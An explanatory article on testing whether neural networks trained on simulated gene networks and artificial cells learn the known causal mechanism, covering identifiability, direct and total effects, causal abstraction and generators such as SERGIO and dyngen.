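# Testing whether neural networks learn true causal structure, using simulated biology with known mechanisms

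## Why test neural networks on invented biology

Neural networks can now predict many things about living cells, such as a cell's type or how its activity will change when one gene stops working. A network can predict accurately by capturing the mechanism that produced the data, or by capturing only patterns that usually accompany that mechanism. In real cells it is hard to tell which has happened, because biologists know only part of the mechanism. Researchers can get around this by inventing the biology. They write a simulation program, called the generator, that produces artificial cells, proteins or evolving lineages according to rules they choose. Those rules, including the causal links they contain, are the true mechanism. The researchers then train a neural network on the generator's output and compare the network's internals with the rules.

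### Genes, gene networks and perturbations

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for making a molecule, usually a protein. To use a gene, the cell first copies it into RNA, and biologists use the amount of that RNA to measure how active the gene is. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, so a neuron differs from a liver cell mainly in which genes are active and how strongly.

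Much of the control comes from transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and raise or lower the activity of particular genes. Transcription factors are products of genes, so genes control other genes. The whole set of these causal links is the gene network, which is part of the organism and unrelated to a neural network. Each link has a direction, a sign (activating or repressing) and a strength, and links can form chains and loops.

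A causal link from gene A to gene B means that B changes when somebody sets A by hand. Two things can be correlated without such a link. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, use the standard example of a barometer, which predicts a storm well because it falls beforehand. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm, because low air pressure causes both. The biological equivalent of pushing the needle is a perturbation, a deliberate change to the organism such as switching one gene off or forcing it on. If A controls B and B controls C, silencing A changes both B and C. A's direct effect is its influence along its own links (here, on B), and its total effect is everything that changes once that influence has spread.

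### What training does and does not reward

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, which start out random. During training, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. Nobody writes in the rules of the subject. The network computes many intermediate values between input and output, and their pattern for a given input is the network's representation of that input. Researchers can read these values, and can also overwrite some of them to see whether the output changes. This is an intervention on the neural network, as opposed to a perturbation of the organism.

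Single-cell foundation models are large neural networks pretrained on gene activity measured in many individual cells. One of the best known, scGPT, was pretrained on data from more than 33 million cells, according to *PertReason* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the effects of perturbations. During pretraining, scGPT has to predict the activity of genes whose values are hidden. Another model, Geneformer, takes as input a list of a cell's genes ranked by activity. After pretraining, developers can fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a narrower task like naming cell types.

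Training a neural network to fill in missing values rewards it for using any pattern that improves its predictions. Suppose gene A drives both B and C, B is about twice as active as A, C is about three times as active as A, and the measurements leave out A. The network can learn to predict C by multiplying B by 1.5, which will nearly always be right in ordinary cells. But if an experimenter silences B in a cell where A is 10, C stays at 30 because B never influenced it, while the network predicts 0.

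### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

The clearest demonstration that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying mechanism comes from astronomy. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and turned the orbits into 10 million sequences of positions. They trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position in these sequences. Its predictions for solar systems it had never seen reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

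Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics. They fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as training data, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force across 10,000 solar systems, then analyzed its predictions with symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include the distance.

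These formulas don't show that the transformer has learned these laws, since symbolic regression will return some formula for any set of bad predictions. But the same procedure recovered Newton's law from every sample when applied to a control predictor that received the true masses, velocities and positions. In a broader test with 100 small artificial tasks, the transformer also gave similar answers for orbits in very different physical states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

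Part of the failure came from how the transformer received its data. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the orbit study divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own randomly initialised code, so the codes for neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as those for distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. A linear readout from the trained codes recovered position with an R² of about 0.86, which is too coarse for accurate distances, and gravity depends on distance.

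Liu and colleagues therefore supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers, added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from compounding, and varied how many past positions the transformer received. When it received only the current and previous positions, which is all that Newton's equation needs, a probe (a small predictor trained to read a chosen quantity from a representation) recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it received 100 positions, the R² for force dropped to about 0.9, while the R² for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse rose to about 0.998. So transformers can come to represent forces, at least in this simplified version of the task. But the transformers given more positions, which fitted ellipses, predicted future positions more accurately, so choosing the network with the lowest error would have meant choosing one that represented force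 less accurately.

An experiment with the board game Othello shows how little of the underlying state a network may need to make good predictions. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network that had learned to predict moves from game transcripts so that it would reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the real board. Pretraining had rewarded legal moves, and the network had retained enough information about the board to predict them.

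### Why real cells make a poor answer key

Vafa and colleagues could check the transformer's forces against Newton's law. Nobody has an equivalent for a human cell. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) say they built an artificial system of 128 genes because real perturbation data generally come without reliable knowledge of the regulatory links.

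Researchers who work with real cells have no true causal graph to compare a neural network against, so they have to use substitutes. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) includes an experiment on a neural network that predicts whether blood cells have been exposed to interferon-β, an immune signalling protein. The experiment relies on OmniPath, a collection of prior knowledge that is not specific to those cells, and on a gene network that the program SCENIC inferred from the data. Neither is fully reliable, because a link missing from a database may be absent from the cell or laboratories may never have looked for it, and an inferred network contains any errors made in inferring it.

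Databases also cover genes unevenly, because biologists have studied some for decades and others hardly at all. A pattern inside a neural network may seem to match a known pathway (a group of genes that work together) only because its genes are very active or very well documented.

Perturbation screens, in which a laboratory alters many genes one at a time and measures the results, test the effects of direct intervention, but they are still an imperfect answer key. The usual sequencing methods destroy the cell, so researchers have to compare different cells before and after the change, and the measurements are noisy. A screen also records total effects, so researchers still have to work out the direct links. In practice, the ranking of methods for inferring gene networks can flip when a researcher changes the tissue, the reference database or the list of candidate genes.

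### Did the network learn it, and does the tool report it?

A generator produces data from a known mechanism, so a researcher can test separately whether the neural network learned that mechanism and whether the interpretability tool, the method for reading the network, correctly reports what the network learned.

The neural network that fills in C by multiplying B by 1.5 depends on B for its prediction, although no link runs from B to C in the gene network. A tool that reports this dependence describes the neural network correctly, but it would be wrong if the report were read as a description of the gene network. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also separates the process that generated the data from the features that influence a prediction. If a tool is judged on whether it identifies those features, it is correct when it exposes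 a network's reliance on a spurious correlation.

Scoring tools directly against the generator ignores this distinction. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that a trained network is not guaranteed to use the features that produced the labels. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes a small network, trained on synthetic data, that divided up the inputs in a way that disagreed with the importance scores derived from the generator. A tool that disagreed with those scores could have been describing the network faithfully.

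A tool might produce a respectable agreement score even on an untrained network by picking up correlations already present in the inputs. A real match therefore has to beat a null comparison, which is the score obtained against a scrambled mechanism or an untrained network. A researcher can also build a neural network to carry out a chosen algorithm, so that its inner workings are known in advance. This provides a clean test of the tool, but it is uncertain whether the tool would do as well on a network trained in the ordinary way.

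Posner and colleagues argue that interpretability research explains the network, not the world. They cite work in which the attention patterns of single-cell foundation models reflected which genes were active together more than causal regulation. If the network never learned the mechanism in training, no tool can extract it. They conclude that training has to encourage mechanisms to form. Researchers can test that claim with invented biology by changing the training and checking whether the network matches the known mechanism more closely.

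### A radio and a microprocessor

Biologists thought of testing their methods on a solved problem long before single-cell foundation models existed. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined his colleagues using the methods of molecular biology to repair a broken transistor radio. They would sort the parts by colour and shape, then remove them one at a time from working radios to see which removals stopped the radio from playing. This would identify some vital parts, and occasionally a visibly burnt component to replace. It would fail if several tunable components were out of adjustment, because neither their appearance nor their connections would show it. Lazebnik blamed biology's lack of a formal, quantitative language. His point also applies to invented gene networks, where an answer key consisting only of arrows would omit the strengths of the links.

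In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers. They analysed the chip's activity as it ran the start of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), and they had access to every connection and voltage.

Disabling the transistors one at a time showed that 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. Some others stopped only one game, although the transistors carry out elementary operations such as addition and none is specific to a game. Anybody who did not know the chip would see signs of a "Donkey Kong transistor" in that result. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A test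 of whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's found several true influences, but in Pitfall it missed the effect of the accumulator (which holds the results of calculations) on the registers (small stores of working data). A method for compressing the chip's activity into a few components found its clock and its read-write signal.

None of the analyses produced the account that a student of electrical engineering could give, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, routes data through an arithmetic unit and stores the result. Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor, and that removing parts of the chip would have been more informative with tasks that isolate a single operation. Even so, there is little reason to trust a method on a larger system if it misleads on a small deterministic chip. The parallel with neural networks is close, since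 researchers also disable parts of them and look for units that respond to some quantity of interest.

### The 2026 proposal

The programme in its present form dates from August 2026, when it appeared as two entries in a list of 109 open problems about the inner workings of biological neural networks. Problem 76 is to build artificial cells, gene networks, proteins or evolutionary systems with exactly known mechanisms, train neural networks on them from simple to complex, and test whether the networks' representations track the known causal structure. Problem 103 is to test whether interpretability methods recover the mechanisms behind both the data and the network's predictions. Each entry is two sentences long, and neither specifies a generator, a neural network or a pass mark.

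The same list grades results by six levels of evidence, in rising order:

1. A researcher can decode some biological property from the network.
2. An internal feature has a coherent biological interpretation.
3. The feature adds information beyond simple baselines and known confounders.
4. Intervening on the feature changes the network's computation.
5. The result carries over to other data, networks or species, or becomes a tool in its own right.
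6. The result predicts a previously unknown biological fact, which a later experiment then confirms.

On this account, most of the hard work begins between levels three and five. The clock signal in the microprocessor would sit near the bottom of the scale, because it could be decoded but finding it explained little. Invented biology is most useful up to level four, where the researcher controls every confounder and can check an interpretation against the simulation's rules instead of a database. It can support part of level five, through transfer from one artificial system to another. It cannot support level six, because a discovery about an invented cell is about the generator, not about real biology.

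Researchers have tried parts of this programme separately, but no published study appears to have run the whole sequence. The researcher first decides what would count as a match, before seeing any results that might tempt them to loosen the criteria. They then build the generator, either for gene networks and cells or for proteins and lineages, and check that its output doesn't reveal the mechanism through an artifact of the simulation. Next, they arrange the artificial systems from easy to hard, with each level of difficulty called a rung, and train neural networks on them. After training, they use probes and sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite a representation as a few active features from a large dictionary) to find what the representation contains, and interventions to find which parts of it the network uses. Finally, they test how much of the result holds for real cells.

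## Deciding what would count as a match

A researcher who says a neural network learned the mechanism could mean several things. The network might contain the right variables but connect them wrongly, or have the right connections with the wrong strengths. Some of these claims are harder to establish than others, and some are unfair as tests because the training data would look the same whichever mechanism produced them. The researcher therefore needs to choose a target, and check that the data allow a network to reach it, before training starts.

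### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a standard way of writing down a mechanism. It consists of a list of variables and one equation for each, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. For three genes it might be:

- A = noise
- B = 2A + noise
- C = 0.5B + noise

These equations work in one direction only. The second one means that A sets B, so an experimenter who changes B directly does not change A. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each variable it helps to set, which here gives A → B → C.

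The researcher represents a perturbation by replacing one gene's equation with a chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged. For example, silencing gene B means replacing its equation with B = 0. Researchers who study causality write this as do(B = 0) to distinguish it from observing cells in which B happens to be 0.

A generator written this way offers six possible targets, roughly from weakest to strongest:

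1. Hidden variables, which affect the data without appearing in them. One example is whether the DNA around a gene is open enough for transcription factors to attach.
2. Which pairs of genes have a direct link.
3. The direction of each link.
4. The sign of each link, activating or repressing.
5. The strength of each link.
6. The full rule by which a gene's inputs combine.

The full rule also specifies how a gene's links combine. Gene C might switch on when either A or B is active, or only when both are. C has two activating links in both cases, but it behaves differently when only A is active. Hidden variables are a somewhat separate target, since a researcher could find one inside a neural network without learning anything about the links.

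### What the training data can settle

A target is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind used in training would determine it. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) defines a target as identifiable if it has the same value in all processes that would generate exactly the same observable data. If its value differs among those processes, collecting more data of the same kind won't help. The researcher has to add a different kind of data or justify an assumption that rules some of the processes out.

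Suppose X, Y and Z are the activities of three genes, each scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with Gaussian noise. The correlation is 0.8 between X and Y, 0.5 between Y and Z, and 0.4 between X and Z. The chain X → Y → Z fits these correlations, with Y = 0.8X + noise and Z = 0.5Y + noise. X affects Z only through Y, so the correlation between X and Z is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. But the correlations fit just as well if Y causes both X and Z, with X = 0.8Y + noise and Z = 0.5Y + noise, because the correlation between X and Z is again 0.8 × 0.5.

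With Gaussian noise, the averages, variances and correlations fix the entire distribution, so the two mechanisms produce identical data from unperturbed cells. They come apart when somebody sets a gene by hand:

| Perturbation | Chain: X → Y → Z | Common cause: Y → X and Y → Z |
|---|---|---|
| Set X to +1 | Y rises by 0.8 and Z by 0.4 | Y and Z don't change |
| Set Y to +1 | X doesn't change and Z rises by 0.5 | X rises by 0.8 and Z by 0.5 |
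| Set Z to +1 | X and Y don't change | X and Y don't change |

Perturbing X or Y separates the two mechanisms, while perturbing Z is useless for this purpose.

This matters for a neural network that learns by filling in missing values, as scGPT does in pretraining. Under either mechanism, the best guess for Y is about 0.71X + 0.21Z and the best guess for Z is 0.5Y, so training on unperturbed cells does not favour the chain over the common cause. Any resemblance between the network's internals and the correct mechanism would be luck or a side effect of its design, and it would be unfair to count a resemblance to the wrong mechanism as a failure.

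Data from unperturbed cells still provide some information about the links. Once Y is known, X doesn't help predict Z, which suggests that X and Z have no direct link (assuming that no hidden variable affects them and that no two influences cancel exactly). The data also rule out a mechanism in which X and Z independently cause Y, because X and Z would then be uncorrelated. So the existence of a link can be identifiable even when its direction isn't. If the generator uses skewed noise or curved responses, the direction can also be detectable in unperturbed data.

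Hidden variables add a complication, because the data don't determine their names or units. Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction*, studied hidden cell states that change over time. They proved that if a learned system has the same form as the true one and fits the data exactly, it recovers the variables that respond to perturbations, up to reordering and rescaling. It recovers only some mixture of the variables that don't respond.

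Even this requires a varied set of perturbations. For five responsive variables, the theorem requires ten perturbation conditions besides the reference condition, and none can be redundant in how it changes the averages and spreads of the noise. Each responsive variable also needs a condition that cuts it off from its causes. The theorem also assumes that the hidden state can be worked out exactly from the measured genes, which would not be true of a generator with realistic measurement noise. A fair test should not require a neural network to reproduce the generator's numbering or scale, or to recover separate copies of variables that no perturbation moved.

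### Direct and total effects

Perturbation data can reveal direction, but they usually record total effects rather than direct ones. A simple equation for gene activity over time shows how much this matters:

dx = (Ax + g)dt + noise

Here x is the list of gene activities, dx is its change over a short time dt, and g is a constant push on each gene. A is a table of link strengths, where the entry in row j and column i is the influence of gene i on gene j. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this equation for their 128-gene system.

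Take three genes, with gene 1 acting on gene 2 with strength 2 and gene 2 acting on gene 3 with strength 0.5. The diagonal entries are −1, so each gene's activity decays unless something keeps it up:

```
      from gene:   1     2     3
to gene 1         -1     0     0
to gene 2          2    -1     0
to gene 3          0    0.5   -1
```

A constant push of 1 on gene 1 has direct effects of 2 and 0 on genes 2 and 3, as listed in gene 1's column of the table. The total effects are how far each gene has moved once the system settles, when the average change in each gene is zero. Gene 1 settles where −x₁ + 1 = 0, so it has risen by 1. Gene 2 settles where 2x₁ − x₂ = 0, so it has risen by 2. Gene 3 settles where 0.5x₂ − x₃ = 0, so it has risen by 1. The total effects on genes 2 and 3 are therefore 2 and 1. In general, a push g has total effects −A⁻¹g, where A⁻¹ is the inverse of the table.

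A neural network trained to predict the settled state should predict that pushing gene 1 raises gene 3. That prediction will look wrong if a researcher compares it with the list of direct links, because the list has no link from gene 1 to gene 3. Comparing it with the total effects will show that it is right, but not that the network represents the route through gene 2.

Pushing gene 1 cannot establish the route either. If gene 1 acted directly on gene 3 with strength 1, and gene 2 had no influence on gene 3, pushing gene 1 would still have a total effect of 2 on gene 2 and 1 on gene 3. Pushing gene 2 distinguishes the two systems, because gene 3 rises by 0.5 in the original and not at all in the alternative.

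In a linear system where every gene is measured, a researcher can recover all the direct strengths from settled data. Pushing each gene in turn by a known amount gives the full table of total effects, and inverting that table gives every entry of A. In practice, the inversion can magnify measurement errors, and leaving a gene out of the measurements changes the apparent links among the rest. If the sizes of the pushes are unknown, the calculation recovers only the relative strengths of the entries in each gene's row, and a pass mark for strength should allow for that.

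*Causal Modeling with Stationary Diffusions* (2023) proposes using equations like this one in place of structural equations. They suit gene networks because they can include feedback loops, which most structural causal models exclude. But a system with loops may not settle after a perturbation. If a gene activates itself and a second gene limits its expression, fixing the second gene at a constant level can let the first gene's expression grow without limit. Sokol (2013), in *Intervention in Ornstein-Uhlenbeck SDEs*, discusses when linear systems of this type still settle after an intervention, and calculates the resulting averages and variances in simple cases. Before scoring total effects, a researcher should check that the perturbed system settles, because otherwise those effects may not exist.

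### What a good predictor should represent

Even when the mechanism is identifiable, the best predictor doesn't have to contain anything that looks like the causal graph. Suppose a gene's DNA is either open or closed, with equal probability, and stays in that state. The data include only repeated readings of the gene's activity, not the state of the DNA. Each reading has an 80% chance of being high if the DNA is open and a 20% chance if it is closed. After one high reading, the probability that the DNA is open is 80%. After two, it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%, and the next reading has about a 76% chance of being high.

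A perfect predictor of the next reading has to represent that probability in some form. The probabilities of the hidden states given the observations so far are called a belief state. The predictor calculates this from the reading back to the DNA, while the arrow in the causal graph goes from the DNA to the reading, so it would be a mistake to look for a copy of the causal graph inside the predictor.

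In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) tested this on small transformers. They trained the transformers to predict the next symbol from a process with three hidden states, each of which tends to emit its own symbol. A belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences of symbols form a fractal known as the belief-state geometry. When Piotrowski and colleagues reduced the transformer's final activity to its main dimensions, they found a pattern that closely matched this fractal.

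They found a different fractal one step earlier, after the transformer's attention mechanism had combined information from the preceding symbols. Exact updating processes the symbols in order, with each new belief depending on the last, whereas attention processes the whole sequence at once and adds up a separate contribution from each symbol. Piotrowski and colleagues wrote down a version of the updating rule that only adds up separate contributions, and it predicted both the intermediate pattern and how quickly the weight on earlier symbols falls with distance.

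So a researcher who had looked only at the intermediate layer might have concluded that the transformer had not learned the process. The process had only three hidden states, and it is uncertain how clearly such a pattern would appear for a gene network with dozens of hidden variables. But the generator can still be used to calculate what the pattern should be. The network's representation of a hidden variable should be compared with the belief of an ideal observer who has the same data, rather than with the variable's true value. In the DNA example, a neural network that represents 0.94 after two high readings has done as well as possible, even in cells whose DNA is closed.

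### What single-gene perturbations can miss

An ordinary structural causal model has a fixed graph, but in a cell, a link may exist only in certain circumstances. For example, a transcription factor can't control a gene if the DNA around the gene is closed. In *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models*, Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) add a layer in which a context, such as cell type or DNA accessibility, influences which links form and which rules they follow before the genes take their values. The ordinary model is the special case in which the links and rules never vary. Both the context and the links may be missing from the data.

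Orujlu and colleagues proved that, when the links are hidden, setting genes to chosen values can fail to distinguish a common weak link from a rare strong one. In their example, genes 1 and 2 are each either on or off, and a link from gene 1 to gene 2 exists in half of the cases. Without the link, gene 2 is on with probability 0.5. With it, the probability is 0.2 when gene 1 is off and 0.8 when gene 1 is on. Averaged over all cases, gene 2 is on with probability 0.35 when gene 1 is set to off and 0.65 when it is set to on. The averages are the same if the link exists in 80% of cases and the probabilities with the link are 0.3125 and 0.6875.

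Changing the link itself reveals the difference. If the researcher makes gene 2 copy gene 1 wherever the link exists, the averages become 0.25 and 0.75 with the rare link, and 0.10 and 0.90 with the common one.

They checked the same idea in SERGIO, a program that simulates gene activity in single cells. One system had 10 regulatory sites with a strength of 0.12 each, and the other had 6 sites with a strength of 0.20 each, for a total of 1.2 in both. When the researchers set the regulator's activity, the distance between the two systems' outputs averaged 0.016 on a standard measure. When they gave every site in both systems the same new strength, it averaged 1.28, about 80 times as large. However, SERGIO allows only one link between a regulator and its target, so the researchers had to represent the number of sites through the overall strength of that link. The large gap therefore follows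 almost directly from the arithmetic. In a more detailed simulation of a human retina, where they could block individual connections between cells, the corresponding ratio was only about 3, based on two simulated patches of tissue.

Missing perturbation labels can also hide a difference between systems. Orujlu and colleagues built two SERGIO systems with the same pair of regulators but swapped the activator and repressor roles. When the perturbation hit one of the two regulators at random and the data didn't record which, the outputs of the two systems were statistically indistinguishable. When the data did record which regulator was set, the outputs separated almost completely. A neural network trained on perturbed cells without the names of the perturbed genes may therefore be unable to learn whether those genes activate or repress their targets.

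Single-gene perturbations also fail to detect redundant regulators. If C is active whenever A or B is, and both are normally active, silencing either one alone leaves C unchanged, just as it would if C had no regulators. Only silencing A and B together reveals the links.

A generator can perturb links and pairs of genes as easily as single genes, and it can also vary the context. In another SERGIO test, Orujlu and colleagues set accessibility to seven levels, sampled whether a link formed, and fitted a curve that predicted the probability of a link at five new levels to within about 0.01. They could read the links directly, which a neural network trained on gene activity normally cannot do. If the training data leave out these perturbations, the researcher should drop the corresponding differences from the answer key.

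### Causal abstraction

All these tests concern what a neural network could learn. Showing that its internal calculation matches the mechanism is a further step, because different calculations can give the same outputs. Orujlu and colleagues use the formulas x(y + z) and xy + xz as an example. The two agree for all inputs, so with x = 2 and y = z = 1, both give 4. But they give different answers if we change x to 3 in just one multiplication. The formula x(y + z) has only one multiplication, so its answer becomes 6. In xy + xz, the other multiplication still uses 2, so the answer becomes 5.

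The strongest kind of match is when the true mechanism is a causal abstraction of the neural network. This requires a translation from patterns of activity in the network to values of the variables in the mechanism. For every intervention in an agreed set, changing the network's internal activity and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the mechanism.

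In the three-gene system above, pushing gene 1 raised gene 2 by 2 and gene 3 by 1. Suppose a researcher finds activity in the neural network that seems to represent gene 2, and overwrites it with the pattern for a rise of 4. The predicted rise in gene 3 should then go from 1 to 2, because the link from gene 2 to gene 3 has a strength of 0.5, and the prediction for gene 1 should stay the same. If the prediction for gene 3 doesn't change, the network contains information about gene 2 but doesn't use it as the mechanism does. Researchers usually run such tests as interchange interventions, which copy internal activity from the network's run on one input into its run on another.

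A causal abstraction can leave out most of what happens inside the neural network, as long as the translated part behaves correctly. The choice of translation matters because an arbitrarily complicated one could do the mechanism's calculation itself, and a match would then provide little evidence about the network. Researchers should decide in advance which kinds of translation to allow and which interventions to use.

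The mechanism also has to suit the task. A neural network that predicts the results of perturbations might reasonably be expected to calculate them the way the gene network does. One that fills in missing values should be compared with the best procedure for guessing them, which can involve inferring causes from their effects.

The pass marks in the table below are recommendations, not an established standard. Each score should also beat a null comparison, and the researcher should set the threshold before training.

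| Target | Data needed for training | Evidence that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables | Perturbations varied enough to move each variable in its own way | The representation matches an ideal observer's beliefs on new cells, allowing for reordering and rescaling |
| Which links exist | Unperturbed cells in favourable cases; otherwise perturbations of every gene, and of pairs where genes are redundant | Direct links score higher than pairs of genes connected only through other genes |
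| Direction | Perturbations of the genes at both ends of a link, with the names of the perturbed genes | Changing the cause alters the predicted effect, and the reverse fails unless there is a feedback loop |
| Sign | Named perturbations that record whether activity went up or down | The signs of direct links are correct more often than the mix of activators and repressors would give by chance |
| Strength | Perturbations of known size on every gene, plus changes to the links themselves if links vary between cells | Recovered strengths follow the true ones, up to any scale that the data leave open |
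| Full rule | Several sizes and combinations of perturbation | Predictions hold for new sizes and combinations, including those where simple addition fails |
| Causal abstraction | Data that identify the relevant variables and rules | Interventions on the neural network have the same consequences as the corresponding changes in the mechanism, under a translation chosen beforehand |

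## Generating gene networks and artificial cells

After choosing a target, the researcher needs a generator whose rules contain it. Most generators of artificial cells follow the same steps. The researcher draws a causal graph, gives each link a sign and a strength, and chooses equations that calculate each gene's activity from the levels of its regulators (the genes that control it). The program runs these equations with random fluctuations, runs them again with genes perturbed, and then degrades the results until they resemble laboratory measurements.

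Cannoodt, Saelens and colleagues (2021) note in *Spearheading future omics analyses using dyngen, a multi-modal simulator of single cells* that some popular simulators of single-cell data, such as Splatter and SymSim, concentrate more on the measurement procedure than on the underlying biology. These simulators' output can look convincing, but it isn't generated from a gene network, so there is no known causal structure to compare with what a neural network learns.

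### Drawing the graph

Real gene networks are sparse and contain loops. They fall into modules whose genes mostly regulate each other, and a few genes have far more links than the rest. *MapPFN* (Sextro, Kłos and Dernbach, 2026) imitates these properties with preferential attachment, in which genes that already have many links are more likely to gain new ones. Its simulated networks have one to three modules and an average of 1.5 to 3 regulators per gene.

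The researcher can also borrow a graph from real biology. The generator dyngen starts from a small backbone of transcription factors chosen by the user, then attaches other genes by sampling links from a published collection of gene networks, with at most five regulators per gene by default. *GO-Based Clustering for Learning Cluster-Level Causal Gene Regulatory Networks* (Samad, Zhang and Ribeiro, 2026) uses pieces of the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli*. Mistakes in the borrowed graph don't make the answer key wrong, because the artificial cells are generated from that same graph.

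The next step is to give each link a sign, activating or repressing, and a strength. *SPREd*, which describes a neural network for reconstructing gene networks, uses a typical method. It draws each strength at random between 1 and 5 and makes the link repressing with a probability of 0.2. The researcher should record these proportions, because a neural network that treated every link in these systems as activating would get about 80% of the signs right. A score of 80% is therefore no evidence that a network can tell activating links from repressing ones.

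### The Hill function

The linear equations of the previous section let a regulator's effect grow without limit. In a cell, a gene has only so many places for a transcription factor to attach, and once they are full, more of the factor makes no difference. Most generators represent this with the Hill function:

f(x) = xⁿ / (kⁿ + xⁿ)

Here x is the regulator's level and f(x) is the target's output as a fraction of its maximum. The threshold k is the regulator level that gives half the maximum output, and the exponent n sets how sharply the output rises around that level. With a threshold of 10 and an exponent of 2, a regulator level of 5 gives 25 / (100 + 25), or 0.2. A level of 10 gives 100 / 200, or 0.5, and a level of 20 gives 400 / 500, or 0.8. For a repressor, the output is 1 − f(x), so the same three levels give 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

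| Regulator level | Output with n = 1 | Output with n = 2 | Output with n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The curve affects what a neural network can learn from perturbations. With an exponent of 2, cutting the regulator from 20 to 10 lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.5. Cutting it from 100 to 50 lowers the output only from 0.99 to 0.96, a change that measurement noise would easily hide. The link exists in both cases, but if the training data contain only cells with high levels of the regulator, partial perturbations will barely reveal it.

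### Combining several regulators

When a gene has two regulators, a simulator needs a rule for combining their effects. In dyngen, each regulator is either attached to the gene's DNA or not, which gives four states. The program calculates the probability of each state from Hill functions, multiplies it by the gene's output in that state, and adds up the results.

Suppose both regulators are activators with a threshold of 10 and an exponent of 2, and their levels are 20 and 5. The first is attached with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. If the gene needs both, its output is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If either is enough, its output is 1 − 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.84. If each contributes half of the maximum output, its output is 0.5.

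The number of states doubles with every regulator, so ten regulators would produce 1,024 states. Cannoodt and colleagues therefore use a shorter formula with a setting that runs from 0 (all the activators are needed) to 1 (any one is enough). In this formula, an attached repressor switches the gene off.

Many studies of gene networks use the generator SERGIO, which adds up the contributions of a gene's regulators, so it can't produce a gene that stays off until two regulators are present together. Another program, BoolODE, takes a logical rule for each gene, such as "on if A is present and B is absent", and converts it into continuous equations.

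Rahimimovassagh, Barham and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, built a generator that lets the researcher control how often regulators cooperate. Each artificial system has 80 regulators and 240 target genes, with three regulators per target. A setting from 0 to 1 determines the fraction of targets whose regulators act jointly, through a small random neural network. For the other targets, the regulators' effects simply add up. They then tested programs on picking a target's three regulators from 30 candidates that always included the right ones. Averaged over all settings, a program that scored each regulator separately found the complete set for 5.3% of targets, and one that also scored the set as a whole found it for 11.3%. Choosing at random among the 4,060 possible sets would succeed about 0.02% of the time, so both programs had learned something, but finding all of a gene's regulators is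 much harder than finding most of them.

A drawback of using random neural networks as mechanisms is that a regulator may raise its target's expression in some cells and lower it in others. The researcher still knows which genes regulate which, so the answer key can list the links and their directions, but it cannot label every link as either activating or repressing.

### Noise inside the cell

Two cells with identical rules still differ, because cells make and destroy molecules one at a time, at random moments. Suppose a gene can produce at most 10 RNA molecules an hour, and its regulator is at a level of 20, so it produces 8 an hour. Each molecule has a 10% chance per hour of breaking down, so a cell with 20 of them loses 2 an hour on average.

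The Gillespie algorithm, which dyngen uses, simulates every such event. Production and breakdown together happen 10 times an hour, so the next event comes after six minutes on average and has an 80% chance of being the production of a new molecule. The program draws a random waiting time and a random event, updates the count, recalculates the rates and repeats. The count eventually settles around 80, where production and breakdown balance, and typically varies by about 9.

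SERGIO uses a faster approximation called the chemical Langevin equation, which treats the amount of RNA as a continuous quantity and adds random noise to its average rate of change. In the same example, the amount rises by 0.6 on average over the next six minutes, with a standard deviation of 1. The approximation works well when a cell holds many copies of a molecule, but badly when it holds only two or three.

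This noise is part of the mechanism because it spreads along the links between genes. If a regulator happens to be high in one cell, its targets tend to rise too, so even unperturbed cells carry some information about the gene network. Measurement noise does not spread this way and only obscures the pattern.

### Perturbing and measuring the cells

To simulate a knockout, Sextro and colleagues delete the gene from the gene network and run SERGIO again. Everything else has to stay the same, including the thresholds. Resetting each threshold to the regulator's new average level would cancel much of the knockout's effect on downstream genes.

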